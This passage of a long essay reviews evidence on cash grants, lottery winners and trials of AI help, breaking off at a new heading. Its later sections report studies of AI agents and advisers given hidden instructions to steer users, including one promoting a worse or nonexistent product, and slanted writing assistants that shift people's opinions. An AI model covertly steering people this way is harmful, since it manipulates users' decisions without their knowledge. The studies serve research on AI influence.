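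Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in four American experiments tested a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and withdraws the top-up as earnings rise. In a 1985 review, the economist Philip Robins estimated that it reduced work by about two weeks of full-time employment a year for husbands and three for wives and single mothers. That is close to the recent figure, but a negative income tax also reduces the gain from working. If the scheme takes back 50 cents of every dollar earned, an hour's work pays half as much, and people may work less for that reason alone. Unconditional cash leaves the pay for an hour's work unchanged, so it is better evidence of what people do when they simply have more money.

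### What recipients wanted from a job

The American trial included several questions that come close to measuring preferences. Recipients were more likely than the control group to have searched for a job (about 66% compared with 60%) and to have applied for one (53% compared with 49%). If cash made people passive, we would expect the opposite. Recipients did send fewer applications, about 4.6 in three months compared with 5.5, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

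Recipients might have been choosier about jobs, or they might have been trying less hard to find one. Vivalt and colleagues asked job-seekers what they would require before taking a job. In the comparison group, 70% said interesting or meaningful work and 75% said flexible hours. Among recipients, these shares were 6 and 4 percentage points higher. This is what we would expect if the money let people act on preferences they had been ignoring to pay the rent.

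This pattern could also be due to chance. The researchers tested for an effect on ten requirements. If cash affected none of them, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test, assuming the answers were unrelated. Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Also, only people looking for work answered these questions, and cash had changed who was looking, so the groups being compared may have differed in other ways.

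The other measures of choosiness hardly changed. Recipients did not insist on higher pay or expect to search for longer, and the jobs they applied for paid about the same. Employed recipients also had about the same wages, job satisfaction and say over decisions at work as employed people in the comparison group. Recipients may have formed clearer preferences about work but found no nearby employer offering what they wanted. The data fit at least as well with their preferences not having changed.

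The evidence on plans is firmer. Recipients were 4 percentage points more likely to have an idea for a business, from a base of 58%, and rated themselves slightly more likely to start one within five years. They also took more risk in a gamble for real stakes. These differences survived the correction, though recipients had not started noticeably more businesses by the end of the study. Recipients were also more interested in moving to another area, and slightly more of them moved. Some of the business ideas participants described were modest, such as a vending machine in an apartment block, but if the transfers had made people passive, we would expect recipients to have fewer such ideas.

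*New Research*, a web page on which the co-author Sarah Miller summarises the team's papers, mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society. If so, they valued work more while doing less of it, and anyone who inferred their values from their hours would have got the direction of change wrong.

### Choosing to work less

Vivalt and colleagues interpret the drop in work as a choice. As people's incomes rise, another hour of free time becomes worth more to them than another hour's pay. On this interpretation, the money let people express a preference they already had.

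Ana's case shows why we can even learn more about people's preferences when they work fewer hours. At the moment she can't afford to refuse late shifts, whether she minds them or not. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of nurses who care a great deal about their evenings refuse late shifts, and 5% of other nurses do. If we start with even odds that Ana cares a great deal, seeing her refuse a late shift makes the odds two to one. If all the nurses then received $1,000 a month and the figures rose to 60% and 10%, a refusal would make the odds six to one. A refusal becomes more informative whenever money frees people to act on an existing difference in preferences. If an assistant turned down late shifts for Ana without asking, she could end up with the same rota and we could learn nothing about her preferences from it.

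Lower hours could still come from passivity, but passive people should lose interest in working. In the trial, 90% of the comparison group either had a job or wanted one, and the figure for recipients was only about one percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Passive people should also be slow to react when circumstances change, as Seligman and Maier's dogs were when they could finally escape. Recipients increased their job search in the last year, when they knew the payments were about to end. After the payments stopped, the gap in employment shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

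So choice explains the results better, though not completely. The gap that remained after the payments ended was fairly large, so some people may have permanently lost their attachment to work. The effect on work also grew during the study. People may have been drifting out of the labour market, or they may have been rearranging their lives, which takes time for someone with a lease and a child in school.

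The well-being results are harder to reconcile with the view that recipients chose free time because they wanted it. Recipients felt better in the first year, but the difference had faded by the second and was gone by the end. They may have got used to the extra free time, and a person can be right to prefer something that no longer makes her happier. Or they may have drifted into some of the leisure without much wanting it. Banerjee and colleagues mention the worry that people may value leisure more in the moment than their longer-term selves would like. Time diaries record how someone spent an evening, but not whether she would choose to spend it that way again.

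Recipients were also about 4 percentage points more likely to report a disability, from 31%. Vivalt and colleagues think extra medical care may have led to more diagnoses. They also suggest that some people who were working less came to see themselves as disabled because this eased the stigma of not having a job. If so, they revised their view of themselves to suit their situation, much as the fox revised his view of the grapes. The difference was no longer significant by the final survey.

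### Whether gains outlast the payments

Recipients can turn cash into something they keep. Crosta and colleagues find that households that had received a lump sum, or whose transfer programme had ended, still owned and spent more than households without transfers. The effect on spending faded somewhat after about a year and a half, while the effect on assets held steady. Few studies measured effects beyond four years.

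GiveDirectly reports early results from a longer follow-up in Kenya, in which recipients spent about 12% more than similar households. The charity has an obvious interest in the result. It also acknowledges that most long-term evidence comes from programmes that attach conditions, such as sending children to school.

A family that spends a cash grant on a cow still has the cow after the money is gone, but an assistant's help may leave less behind. If Ana loses her assistant after three years, the dinners it helped with have been eaten and the replies have been sent. She keeps whatever she learned about food, jobs or herself, and how much she learned depends on how much of the choosing she did.

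### Cash or goods that someone else chose

Aid agencies often choose the goods or services they give, which is closer to what Ana's assistant does. A Mexican programme gave some villages a regular box of food and others cash. The economist Jesse Cunha found that families with cash bought different but equally nutritious food, and that their children grew about as well. By this measure the officials had chosen sensibly, but the families chose about as well themselves. But officials could learn which foods people liked from what the families with cash bought, which they could hardly learn by counting the boxes they had delivered.

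The contrast is less sharp when the donor chooses well. A family that receives beans it would have bought anyway can spend the bean money on something else, so the box works much like cash. Similarly, if the assistant plans the dinner Ana would have chosen, she gets the same dinner and some free time. She loses the choice only when the assistant picks something she wouldn't have, or when she would have found out what she wanted while looking at the vegetables in the shop.

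J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households* describes a 2018 study as the first to compare a traditional aid programme directly with roughly the same amount of cash. Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin tested a nutrition and hygiene programme in Rwanda. After about a year, families in the programme had saved more, which it had encouraged them to do. Families given cash of similar value had used it for goals of their own, paying off debts and buying things they could earn money with. Neither group's children were measurably better nourished.

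Donors can also suggest a use for the money without enforcing it. Some programmes in Crosta and colleagues' analysis labelled the money as being for children or food. These programmes had larger effects than unlabelled ones on food consumption and on whether families had enough to eat, but children grew no better and were no more likely to be in school. Other differences between the programmes might explain these results. Still, they suggest that people take a giver's stated purpose seriously even when they are free to ignore it, and an assistant's "you might like this one" could influence people in a similar way.

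Recipients don't always want what donors expect. Plans for a basic income usually assume small, regular payments, because the aim is to cover basic needs. But Banerjee and colleagues report that households in an earlier GiveDirectly programme in Kenya, when given the choice, overwhelmingly took a lump sum over regular payments of equal value.

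## Studies of lottery winners

The cash trials mostly paid modest sums for a limited time. A lottery can give someone several years' pay at once, and researchers can use tax records to track what winners do over the next decade. If a permanently easier life made people passive or less sure of what they wanted, the effect should be visible among people who won large prizes.

People who buy more lottery tickets win more often, and they may differ from other players in ways that matter, so researchers compare players who had the same chance of winning. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, a 2017 study of about 200,000 Swedish players by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, does this for three lotteries. In one, it matches each big winner with up to 100 people of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month and did not win a big prize. In another,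 people with a winning scratch card go on a morning television show and draw a second card, which sets their prize at anything from 50,000 to 5 million kronor (about $7,000 to $700,000). Everyone who draws has already won a place on the show, so the size of their prize depends only on luck.

### The 1978 study

The best-known study of lottery winners, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), had no such design. The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major winners with 22 other people and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.0 on average, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0.

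The psychologists expected winners to gain little happiness, because ordinary pleasures would seem dull next to the thrill of winning and people would get used to whatever the money bought. The winners did report less enjoyment of everyday things such as eating breakfast. If good fortune caused this, an assistant that served Ana an excellent dinner every night might make her enjoy toast less. But the finding comes from the same 22 winners, who may have enjoyed breakfast less than other people before they won.

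These data fall well short of showing that winning the lottery makes nobody happier. With 22 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference (about d = 0.9), so it could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile gain. It also recorded each person's happiness at a single point, so it could not show the rise and subsequent fall that define adaptation. According to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on well-being, an influential 1984 review by the psychologist Ed Diener reported that winners were no happier than other people and quadriplegics no less happy, although the accident victims in the study had been less happy. The chapter also reports that nobody ever replicated the study and that better research decades later found that winners were happier.

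### More satisfied, but not clearly happier

Some of that better research comes from Sweden, where the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 people in autumn 2016 who had played in one of two lotteries. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or about $210,000, between 5 and 22 years earlier. The economists published their results in 2020, and the Swedish Institute for Social Research summarises them in *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*.

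Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference had not faded after ten years. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but that difference was not statistically significant. The survey included a mental health index, which covered anxiety, concentration and whether people felt able to solve everyday problems. The summary reports a clear overall gain only for life satisfaction. The question about everyday problems is the closest thing in any of these surveys to a question about helplessness, but the index combines it with several other questions.

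Lindqvist suggests that people answer questions about happiness by thinking of how they feel at the moment, and questions about satisfaction by considering whether they have what they can reasonably expect from life. Similarly, according to the textbook chapter, satisfaction is a comparison between a person's life and her ideal of it, while emotions respond mostly to change. Someone who paid off her mortgage nine years ago is still closer to the life she wanted, but she no longer feels delighted about it.

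On this account, the lasting gain in satisfaction implies that winners' ideals rose more slowly than their wealth, or hardly at all. If their ideals had risen as fast, they would have ended up no more satisfied than before. Winners were much more content with their finances but no more content with their health, friends or family, so the money seems to have met a want they already had without changing how they judged the rest of their lives. They might instead have lowered their other expectations, but it is hard to see why a windfall would cause that.

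The gain also lasted far longer than the one in the American cash trial, which had faded by the second year. One likely reason is that most of the Swedish winners still had a significant part of their money ten years later.

### How much less winners work

Economists have measured how winning affects earnings, but they report the effect in different units. *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) is based on a survey of people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. The lottery paid major prizes in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, and each dollar of yearly payment lowered a winner's yearly earnings by about 11 cents. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used official records on American winners and found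 that an extra dollar of unearned income lowered household earnings by about 50 cents. Cesarini and colleagues report the effect as a share of the prize.

| Study | Whose earnings | Result as reported | Yearly fall in earnings per $100 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbens and colleagues | Massachusetts winners | 11 cents per dollar of yearly payment | About $0.55 |
| Cesarini and colleagues | Swedish winners | 1.1% of the prize each year | $1.10 (about $1.35 including spouses) |
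| Golosov and colleagues | American households | 50 cents per dollar of unearned income | $1.30 in the lowest-income quarter, $3.10 in the highest |

Much of the gap between 11 cents and 50 cents comes from the units. A Massachusetts winner with a $100 prize got $5 a year for 20 years, and her earnings fell by 11% of that, or $0.55 a year. At 5% interest, the payments were worth about $62 when she won, or about $44 if she lost 30% to tax. Per $100 of that after-tax value, her earnings fell by about $1.26 a year, which is close to the Swedish figure.

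The 50 cents in the newer American study is per dollar of income in one year, but a prize has to cover many years. Spread over 30 years at 2% interest, $100 provides about $4.50 a year, and half of that is roughly $2.20. This is between the figures for the lowest-income and highest-income quarters, which come from the January 2023 version of Golosov and colleagues' paper.

Some of the remaining difference arises because the American study counts whole households. Including the winner's spouse raises the Swedish estimate by 23%, to about $1.35, which almost matches the estimate for the lowest-income quarter of Americans. Higher-income Americans cut their earnings by much more, but they may not be taking much more time off, since two free hours a week cost someone earning $60 an hour three times as much as someone earning $20. Wages also vary more in the United States than in Sweden, which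 would widen the gap between the estimates even if people in both countries wanted the same amount of free time. Nobody has separated these explanations, and Americans may simply respond more strongly.

By any of these measures, few winners stop working because of a typical prize. Swedes who won $140,000 earned about $1,500 less a year, or 5.5% of average earnings. If this drop came entirely from shorter hours, it would equal about two hours of a 40-hour week. The drop was immediate and lasted more than ten years without growing much. If winners had gradually lost the habit of making an effort, their earnings should have kept falling further behind those of other players.

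### Who keeps working, and why

Very large prizes led many winners to leave work, but some kept earning. Imbens and colleagues included 43 winners in their study whose prizes paid more than $100,000 a year. The payments averaged about $160,000 a year, roughly nine times the $17,000 or so these winners had earned before. The share with any earnings fell from 70% in the year before the win to 33% six years after it. Among people who had won only small one-time prizes, the share fell from 69% to 57% over the same period, partly because many were near retirement.

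In a 2004 survey of 117 winners, Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao found that about 85% had kept working. Winners were more likely to continue if work was important in their lives and if the prize was smaller. This fits the idea that money lets people act on preferences they already have. But the researchers didn't ask winners how important work was to them until after the win, so self-perception theory could also explain why those who kept working rated it as more important. A winner who still goes to the office every morning may conclude that she must care about her job.

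Most of the Swedish response came from winners working fewer hours. They were no more likely than other players to change employer, industry or occupation. This is surprising if many people stay in the wrong job only to pay the rent. Perhaps most winners already had jobs that suited them. Others may have been able to afford a change but had none in mind. London's commuters stuck to worse routes until a strike made them try others, and winners may likewise stay in a job because they haven't seen the alternatives. Money would pay for Ana's retraining, but she would also need to learn that school nursing exists, and a good assistant could tell her that.

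Swedish lottery winners earned less from self-employment after they won, while several earlier studies of other windfalls found that people became more likely to work for themselves. The Roosevelt Institute's *Understanding the Effects of Windfalls* (2023), a review of the evidence, concludes that a large windfall can make investment and entrepreneurship possible. A windfall would matter most to people who have a plan but lack the money for it. Many of the Kenyans who received cash were in that position, and there may have been fewer such people among the Swedish players.

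### What winners spend the money on

The Roosevelt Institute's review finds that people are generally restrained in their spending after a substantial windfall, although popular stories about lottery winners usually end in ruin. The Massachusetts survey supports this finding. About ten years into their payments, winners had put roughly 16% of the money they had received into general savings and spent about 4% on housing and just over 1% on cars.

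Other winners spend faster. Kim and Koh (2025), in *Consumption Responses to Income Shocks through Lottery Winning*, found that people aged 50 to 70 in Singapore spent about half their winnings within a year. Those who had the most trouble getting cash responded most strongly.

Chakrabarti, d'Astous and colleagues (2025), in *Consumption, Savings, and Earnings Responses to Financial Windfalls*, linked about 40,000 Canadian winners to their tax and credit records. The average prize was about 9,500 Canadian dollars, so these are mostly small windfalls. In a preliminary draft, the team estimated that over the first two years, winners in lower-income neighbourhoods spent 29 cents of each dollar on their credit cards and saved 15 cents. Winners in higher-income neighbourhoods spent 15 cents and saved 35. They also cut their earnings by 16 cents per dollar, compared with 5 cents in the lower-income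 areas. (Chakrabarti and colleagues released a later version in October 2026.)

Winners who spend quickly may be impatient, or they may have been short of cash. The Canadian team reproduced the pattern with a model in which people with lower earning power tend to be less patient. In that model, the winners' spending reflects a difference in preferences. But a patient person who has put off a dentist's bill for a year will also spend a windfall quickly, and the Singapore results suggest that a shortage of cash matters a great deal. An assistant that watched Ana spend a prize would also have to tell these explanations apart. If it decided she was impatient when she had only been waiting to replace a broken boiler, it would misjudge what she wanted long after the boiler was replaced.

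### Marriage, divorce and politics

Money also affects more important decisions than buying a car. In *Winning the lottery helps men marry, but briefly raises divorce risk*, Dolan (2026) reports on Swedish winners of about $140,000. Single men who won were roughly 30% more likely to marry within five years. A similar prize nearly doubled married women's short-term risk of divorce.

The divorces may reflect preferences that the women had lacked the money to act on. The effect was brief, which fits this explanation, because if the money had gradually changed what women wanted from marriage, the extra divorces should have been spread over many years. But a sudden prize can also start quarrels that a couple would not otherwise have had. The marriages are even harder to interpret, because each one also depended on the partner's preferences. The prize may have made the men keener to marry, or it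 may have made them more appealing to women they already wanted to marry.

Political views are closer to lasting values. Political scientist Alan Gerber and two colleagues surveyed American winners in 2006 and found that larger prizes made people more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution. Winners' broader views about inequality and the role of government did not change. Their preferences seem to have changed without much change in their values, since someone who now has an estate to leave can turn against the tax without changing their principles.

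In 2014, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee compared British people's views before and after lottery wins. They reported that winners tended to move towards right-wing parties and become less egalitarian, and that the shift grew with the size of the win. Most of the wins were small, so it is surprising that they changed anyone's politics. If the finding is right, comfort can change what people believe is fair without anyone trying to persuade them. An assistant that made Ana's life easier might affect her opinions similarly, even if it never discussed politics with her.

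### Lottery players and other people

Lottery players differ from the general population, though how much depends on the lottery. The Massachusetts sample had a larger share of middle-aged people than the region as a whole, and they earned somewhat less than others of the same age, sex and education. Only 42% of the winners contacted replied. The Swedish study is missing fewer winners, and its sample is more representative. It used official records, which cover nearly everyone, and its largest group held savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest. About half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s. Another of its lotteries raises money for the Social Democratic Party, so its subscribers probably lean left. The Canadian winners resembled other Canadians in their card spending, debts and credit scores.

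Lottery winners, like people who receive cash grants, still make their own choices, and a large prize gives them more to decide, such as whether to work fewer hours, move house or lend money to a cousin. The lottery studies are therefore good evidence only that lasting comfort alone does not make most people passive.

None of these researchers measured how well winners knew their own preferences. They recorded hours worked, purchases and marriages, and sometimes asked how people felt. They didn't ask whether a winner could say what she wanted from the next ten years, or check whether she would give the same answer a month later. Some winners must have hired people to decide things for them. A winner who pays a private banker to invest the prize, a cook to plan meals and an agent to choose holidays lives much more like Ana, but no study has compared such winners with those who kept deciding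 for themselves.

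## Trials of how AI help affects judgment and persistence

An AI assistant often takes part in people's decisions, unlike a cash grant or a lottery prize. Researchers have run randomised trials on how AI help affects what people think and how hard they try. Most of these trials last about an hour or less, and researchers asked people directly what they prefer in only a few of them.

### Opinions set by a coin

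*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports on 50 professional data analysts who worked with an AI agent whose opinions depended on coin flips. The agent was Claude Code, which writes and runs code on request. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, ran the study.

The analysts spent about an hour estimating whether an advice service had made farms more productive. The farms belonged to a fictional cooperative, whose board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and close it otherwise. The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose between crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating costs. They also had to choose a statistical method, whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and whether to give big farms more weight. Each choice had two defensible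 options. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), notes that each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold.

For each of these four decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

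On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time, because a coin had picked its side. Suppose an analyst adopts the agent's option with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses as she would have without it. Then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = 0.86, \qquad \text{so } q = 0.72$$

The study's main estimate is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. It is as if the agent settled 72% of these decisions and the analysts settled the rest.

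### The recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its opinion moved analysts by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points). The true effect could be zero or half as large as the effect on the earlier decisions.

But by that stage the earlier decisions had largely determined the answer. An analyst whose estimate is 7% has little reason to recommend closing the service. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close it, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent could therefore affect the outcome considerably even if no one took its advice on what to recommend.

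Ana's assistant could have the same kind of influence. If it helps her decide that "a good job" means one with a short commute and a high starting salary, she will probably choose the clinic even if the assistant doesn't recommend it.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

People might accept a suggestion when they have no view of their own. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, according to Cornelißen's German account of the study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

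When analysts took a side before the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, so the disagreement mattered. But the 60% probably comes from only a couple of dozen decisions. Of about 200 analytical decisions, the analyst spoke first in at most 46, and the agent would have disagreed in about half of those.

A first opinion about how to weight fictional farms is also easy to give up. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and no real farm depended on their answer. Ana has more at stake when she chooses a job, and she knows far more about her own life than the analysts knew about the cooperative. She might keep her first opinion longer, at least on questions she has thought about before.

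### Whose idea it was

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Cornelißen reports that nobody guessed the agent's opinions had been assigned, and that analysts who had followed it every time were as confident as the others.

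These figures don't show that the analysts were deceiving themselves. A person who hears a good argument and accepts it can fairly call the conclusion her own, and the survey asked about the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest. Still, the explanations revealed very little about how much the agent had contributed. The data scientist Turner (2026) draws the same lesson about asking people how much they relied on AI in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

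Experience may not help people notice when their judgment is being influenced. The Transmitter describes an older experiment, without AI, in which researchers altered the listing prices of houses and asked people to value them. Estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, were swayed as much as undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the house's features. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference among the analysts either. That trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

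### How far to trust the result

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The 72-point effect is too large for such selection to be a serious worry, but the late registration matters more for the borderline result on recommendations.

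A bigger limitation is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary assistant may be more even-handed, but it won't be neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to favour anything, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Coin flips decided which way the agent pushed each analyst in the trial, but in ordinary use an agent like this would push nearly everyone the same way, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

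The study also used only one short task with made-up data, so it didn't test whether analysts would become more sceptical after a month with the same agent, or would stop forming their own opinions before asking it.

### Better work

The agent also seems to have improved the work. Serious errors in method or code affected 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the help was that good, it was sensible to follow the agent in general, even though doing so didn't help with these particular choices.

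However, the comparison wasn't randomised. The 11 of the 61 analysts who worked without AI had chosen to do so, and they may have been less skilled or less familiar with current tools. The group was also small, so 55% of it is only six people. The finding about influence is much stronger than the finding about quality because of the coin flips.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports less favourable results. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, even if it meant finishing less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have both delegated more and made more mistakes.

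### After the assistant disappears

Other trials test whether people try less hard once they lose their AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had a chatbot in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone had to do three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

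| Final three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension, experiment 3 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because they probably couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

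In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.24). Skipping did differ clearly in the reading experiment, which had only 168 people after exclusions. The evidence is therefore fairly good that 15 minutes of AI help makes people perform worse alone, but mixed on whether it makes them give up.

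Losing the chatbot without warning may itself have discouraged people. The second experiment partly controlled for this by also taking away a sidebar from the comparison group, but that sidebar contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had little reason to miss it. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

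### Answers and hints

People's performance seemed to depend on how they used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly took answers from it, and this group solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot.

People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with than those who asked for answers. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the chatbot at all, solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, though both groups had practised without AI. An unused chatbot can hardly have made people better at fractions, so much of that 12-point gap probably comes from who declined to use it. The 11-point gap between hints and answers could have a similar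 explanation, so it doesn't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The groups scored about the same on the earlier test, but it consisted of three easy problems and may not have picked up differences in motivation.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster. Four engineers who delegated all the coding averaged 39%. Two others who had the assistant write the code but then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. Again, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and two people are far too few to generalize from.

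All these tasks have right answers, so, like the nursing-home jigsaws, they provide only indirect evidence about preferences. The results would matter more if working out what one wants takes the same kind of persistence. Comparing a job at a clinic with one at a school is tiring, and a person used to instant answers might settle for whichever comes to mind first, but none of these experiments tested this.

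Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they are capable of. If Ana's assistant always drafts the difficult e-mails to her manager, she may never learn that she is good at negotiating, and so never consider a job that involves it.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Experiments with writing assistants measure opinions more directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences, slanted either for or against social media. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the position the suggestions favored. In a survey afterwards,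 they were also more likely to say they held that position.

Two larger experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people, extended this to political questions, including the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people with felony convictions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports that people's stated attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The average shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. This is as if half the participants had moved one step, such as from "unsure" to "agree".

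The researchers warned some people beforehand that the assistant might be biased and told others afterwards, but neither warning made a meaningful difference to the shift in their attitudes. Such warnings can protect people against misinformation by helping them discount false claims, whereas a slanted suggestion about school tests may not contain a false claim.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. It explains that users in effect write the biased views themselves, and that putting a view into one's own words can lead a person to adopt it, which is close to what self-perception theory would predict. But Particle.news reports that opinions changed even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, so writing down the assistant's words can't be the whole explanation.

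*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation that covers both cases. In this study of how people write with AI, suggestions appeared just as writers were deciding what to say and drew their attention to particular framings of the issue. Someone who rejects a sentence about the cost of prisons may still write her next paragraph about cost. However, the study didn't test cause and effect.

These opinions are closer to values than a choice between two statistical methods is. But the researchers surveyed people right after they wrote, and a half-point shift would matter much less if it faded within hours than if it lasted until an election. They also biased the assistants on purpose. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News) raises the concern that a widely used model with its own bias could sway a whole population.

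### Persuaded, or going along

Someone who adopts an assistant's view may have been persuaded by good reasons or may have deferred to the assistant. If she was persuaded, she judged the reasons herself and would have found them just as convincing in a newspaper. She deferred if she took the view because the assistant held it or because disagreeing was too much trouble, and only then did the assistant's judgment clearly replace her own. Herdağdelen and colleagues say their trial can't distinguish persuasion from deference.

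The results could reflect either persuasion or deferral. Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments may have found them convincing. Or they may have gone along with its choice and borrowed its arguments when asked to explain it, much as people in choice blindness experiments defended faces they hadn't picked. The 39% of decisions in which analysts took no side and asked for no alternatives look more like deferral, but those analysts may have been persuaded without saying so.

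The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An analyst who hears only one side can weigh every reason she is given and still reach the assigned conclusion. It would be unfair to call this deferral, though she has had little to base her judgment on.

A modified version of the trial could separate deferral to the agent from the effect of its arguments. The agent would make an equally strong case for both options and then say it favoured one, again chosen by coin flip. Since the arguments would balance, any remaining tendency to choose the favoured option would come from deferral. If analysts still chose that option 86% of the time, the arguments had probably mattered little. If agreement fell to 60%, then by the formula above the agent's opinion alone would have determined only 20% of the decisions. Hearing both sides might also make people think harder,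 so the researchers would need another group in which the agent stated its opinion without giving reasons.

Asking people again a few weeks later would be less conclusive. An analyst who had been persuaded should still hold the view, while one who had only gone along might return to her old habits. But if she had defended the choice, she might have come to believe in it. People's judgments also change without AI. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found that scientists rated the same research ideas differently at different times, so a follow-up would need a comparison group that had never used the agent.

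Deferring to an assistant is sometimes reasonable. If Ana's assistant has processed hundreds of contracts and flags a clause as unusual, that is good evidence that it is. Its prediction that she would be happier at the clinic is much weaker evidence, because that depends on things she is better placed to find out.

Some AI advisers persuade people with bad reasons. Sahand Sabour and colleagues published a trial with 233 people in September 2026, which Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises. People rated four options for a decision, such as which fitness tracker to choose or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse, in one case a product that didn't exist.

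These advisers raised the share of people preferring the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of the people who consulted them still called them helpful. Here the researchers measured preferences directly and found that people's rankings can change within a single conversation. But a person who wants a tracker because she believes false claims about it still wants the same things from a tracker. Correcting those claims might restore her original ranking, whereas the analysts had no false beliefs to correct.

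### Ten days of thinking about a career

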